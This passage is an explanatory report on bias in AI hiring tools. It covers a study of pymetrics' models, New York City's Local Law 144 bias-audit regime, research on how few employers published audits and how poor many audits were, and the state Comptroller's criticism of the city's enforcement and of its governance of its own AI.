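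People often misquote the main figure. Even the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, when it is a share of their applications. The summary also says the tool "discriminated", which is stronger than the paper's finding of adverse impact. The researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

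These results are striking because pymetrics took more care than the law required. It tried to remove bias from every model, published its own research and let outsiders examine its work. Its researchers had reported no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny, but they had pooled all the applications. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company built them to avoid adverse impact. Both earlier findings can be correct despite these results. Seven models are a small share of the more than 500 that pymetrics used, and a model that treats groups equally in training can still treat them unequally when different people apply.

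### Race data that applicants did not give

The researchers had no self-reported race for about 60% of applicants. They did not try to guess it, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They therefore expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They very likely did undercount the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who report their race may differ from those who don't.

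Employers decide whether pymetrics may collect this information, and some may prefer not to have it, since an employer that never asks about race can't produce a bad impact ratio. Applicants also have reason to skip the question, because they can't be sure the recruiter won't see the answer. An auditor therefore depends on thousands of applicants trusting a company with information they fear it might use against them.

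### The same person rejected by every employer

The pymetrics data also let researchers follow individuals from one employer to the next. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. If the results had been independent, with an average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3% (0.42⁴). Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected every time.

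Some of this is built into the system. The vendor kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one poor result could hurt several applications. Employers also shared 42 of the models, so an applicant who failed one of these at one company would fail it at any other company that used it. In Kline's experiment with invented applications, by contrast, the number of applicants whom every employer ignored was close to what we would expect if employers decided independently.

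Applying more widely helps. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant received 52 recommendations. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a plausible range of jobs, they needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

These people may have been poor candidates, since the researchers had no measure of their ability. If they were good candidates, an impact ratio would not reveal the problem, because the people every model rejects may not share a race or sex. An employer's auditor couldn't find it either, because she sees only one company's applicants. Only the vendor, or someone with access to its records, can count the people its models reject at every company they apply to.

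### New York City's mandatory bias audits

New York City was the first place to make employers publish bias audits of hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

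The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose the auditor and pay the fee. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law would still apply. The guidance also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that hire for different types of job, the method that made the pymetrics results look acceptable.

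Human involvement can exempt a tool from the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and the recruiter's opinion 60% doesn't need an audit. The recruiter who approves 300 recommendations in an hour would probably fail the European test of real involvement. In New York, her employer can decide that her opinion counts for more than the score, and nobody outside the company can check.

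The law also leaves out simple filters, because it applies only where a computer helps to choose the criteria or their weights. If a manager sets a filter to reject everyone with a six-month gap in employment, the employer doesn't have to audit it. Nor does the law cover software that searches a CV database for people who haven't applied, such as the software used at Jobindex.

### Why so few employers published an audit

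Four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs, and others may have made the report too hard to find. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell a law-abiding employer from one that ignores the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so warehouses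 and restaurants may behave differently.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In a related study, people who work for audit firms said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Some also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. This is hearsay from people who sell audits, but it fits employers' incentives. Wright and colleagues estimated that an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year's violations. A published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case, so a lawyer might reasonably advise an employer to risk the fine.

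### What 116 published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of the Fortune 500.

In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure counts audits, so it can't be compared directly with the nine low ratios in 386. A full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of all ratios were low and they were scattered at random, roughly 40% of full audits would contain at least one. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men and women overall.

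Missing data made many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x more applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must lie between

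s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose a tool selected 90 of 200 Black applicants (45%) and 50% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants did not give their race. The true ratio could be as low as 0.60 if all 100 were Black and rejected, or as high as 1.27 if all were Black and selected. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share falls to 28%. The city does not allow auditors to infer race from names, which avoids many wrong guesses but leaves applicants' own answers as the only source.

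Other audits had little to do with real hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data when they have too few real applicants, and 16% of reports used it. In some of these, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores nearly always pass the four-fifths test, however the tool treats real applicants.

Even with real data, the required calculation can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above it. The published audit would report an impact ratio of 1.00, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

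Readers often could not tell whose hiring an audit described. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to repeat some of the same results, probably because the auditor had pooled their data. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the law defines it as each group's rate divided by the highest rate. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

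### One violation or seventeen

The city could have caught these problems by reading the audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief public auditor, reported on how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department had looked at 32 companies that had published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper.

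Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and produced the repeated HireVue results, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces the law.

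The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. A better hotline would only partly solve the problem, because the companies most likely to be breaking the law are those that publish neither a notice nor an audit.

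The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to train staff and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate the 17 cases fully, so nobody has established how many of them were real violations. The 17 cases came from companies that had published at least something, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the companies that published nothing should have done so.

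New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how these tools and other algorithms affect employees.

### New York's record on its own software

The city has asked less of its own agencies than of employers. In 2023, the Comptroller found that the agencies' governance of AI was "incomplete and ad hoc". Smart Cities Dive reports that a follow-up audit, published on 27 August 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. The technology office had still not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

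Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) adds that the city has no complete list of the AI tools its agencies use. Agencies report their own tools, and the risk assessments are voluntary. The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of tools. That is progress, but an agency that forgets a tool or doesn't think of it as AI will leave it off the list, and auditors can't test tools they don't know about. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the tools and take complaints from the public. The city was due to create it by June 2026 and had budgeted for six staff, but had announced little else by September.

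State agencies had similar problems. The Comptroller called central oversight of their AI "inadequate", according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

A public auditor like the Comptroller has an advantage over the others described here because he can publish bad results about the city without its permission. But three years is a long wait for a list of software, and he can't make the city act on his results.

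### What a bias audit leaves out

A bias audit under Local Law 144 doesn't test validity, which is whether the tool's scores predict who will do the job well. The pymetrics study couldn't test this either. Without a validity test, an auditor can't say much about what a bad ratio means. The employer in the worked example may have a legal defence for its ratio of 0.60 if the finance tool measures a skill that the job requires, but if the scores don't predict job performance, the employer is excluding Black applicants for no benefit.

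The New York audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a published audit would give the people suing Workday no figures to support their age and disability claims. Age would be fairly easy to add, because many employers can work it out from their records. Gerchick and colleagues cite research suggesting that industry lobbying helped keep characteristics like age and disability out of the law.

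Bias against disabled applicants is harder to measure. Few applicants disclose a disability to an employer, and a single ratio for all disabled people would group someone who can't use a mouse with someone who took six months off for depression. A timed game might exclude the first person, while a filter for employment gaps might exclude the second. An auditor would learn more by trying the tool with a screen reader, or by submitting matched applications with and without an employment gap, than by calculating a ratio from the few people who disclosed a disability.

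Small racial groups cause a similar difficulty. The city's own example of an audit includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Leaving out small groups is statistically sound, but it means the same groups go uncounted at one employer after another. Pooling data helps, as long as the jobs are similar.

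An audit of a tool's recommendations doesn't cover what the reviewer does with them. Take two employers that each have 200 male and 200 female applicants. At the first, the tool recommends 100 of each, for a female-to-male ratio of 1.00, and the recruiter then rejects 10 of the men and 40 of the women, which lowers the ratio to 0.67. At the second, the tool recommends 100 men and 60 women, for a ratio of 0.60, and the recruiter reinstates 30 of the women, which raises it to 0.90. An auditor who tests only the tool would approve the first employer and flag the second. She has to calculate the ratio both before and after the review, which requires the employer's override log as well as the vendor's scores.
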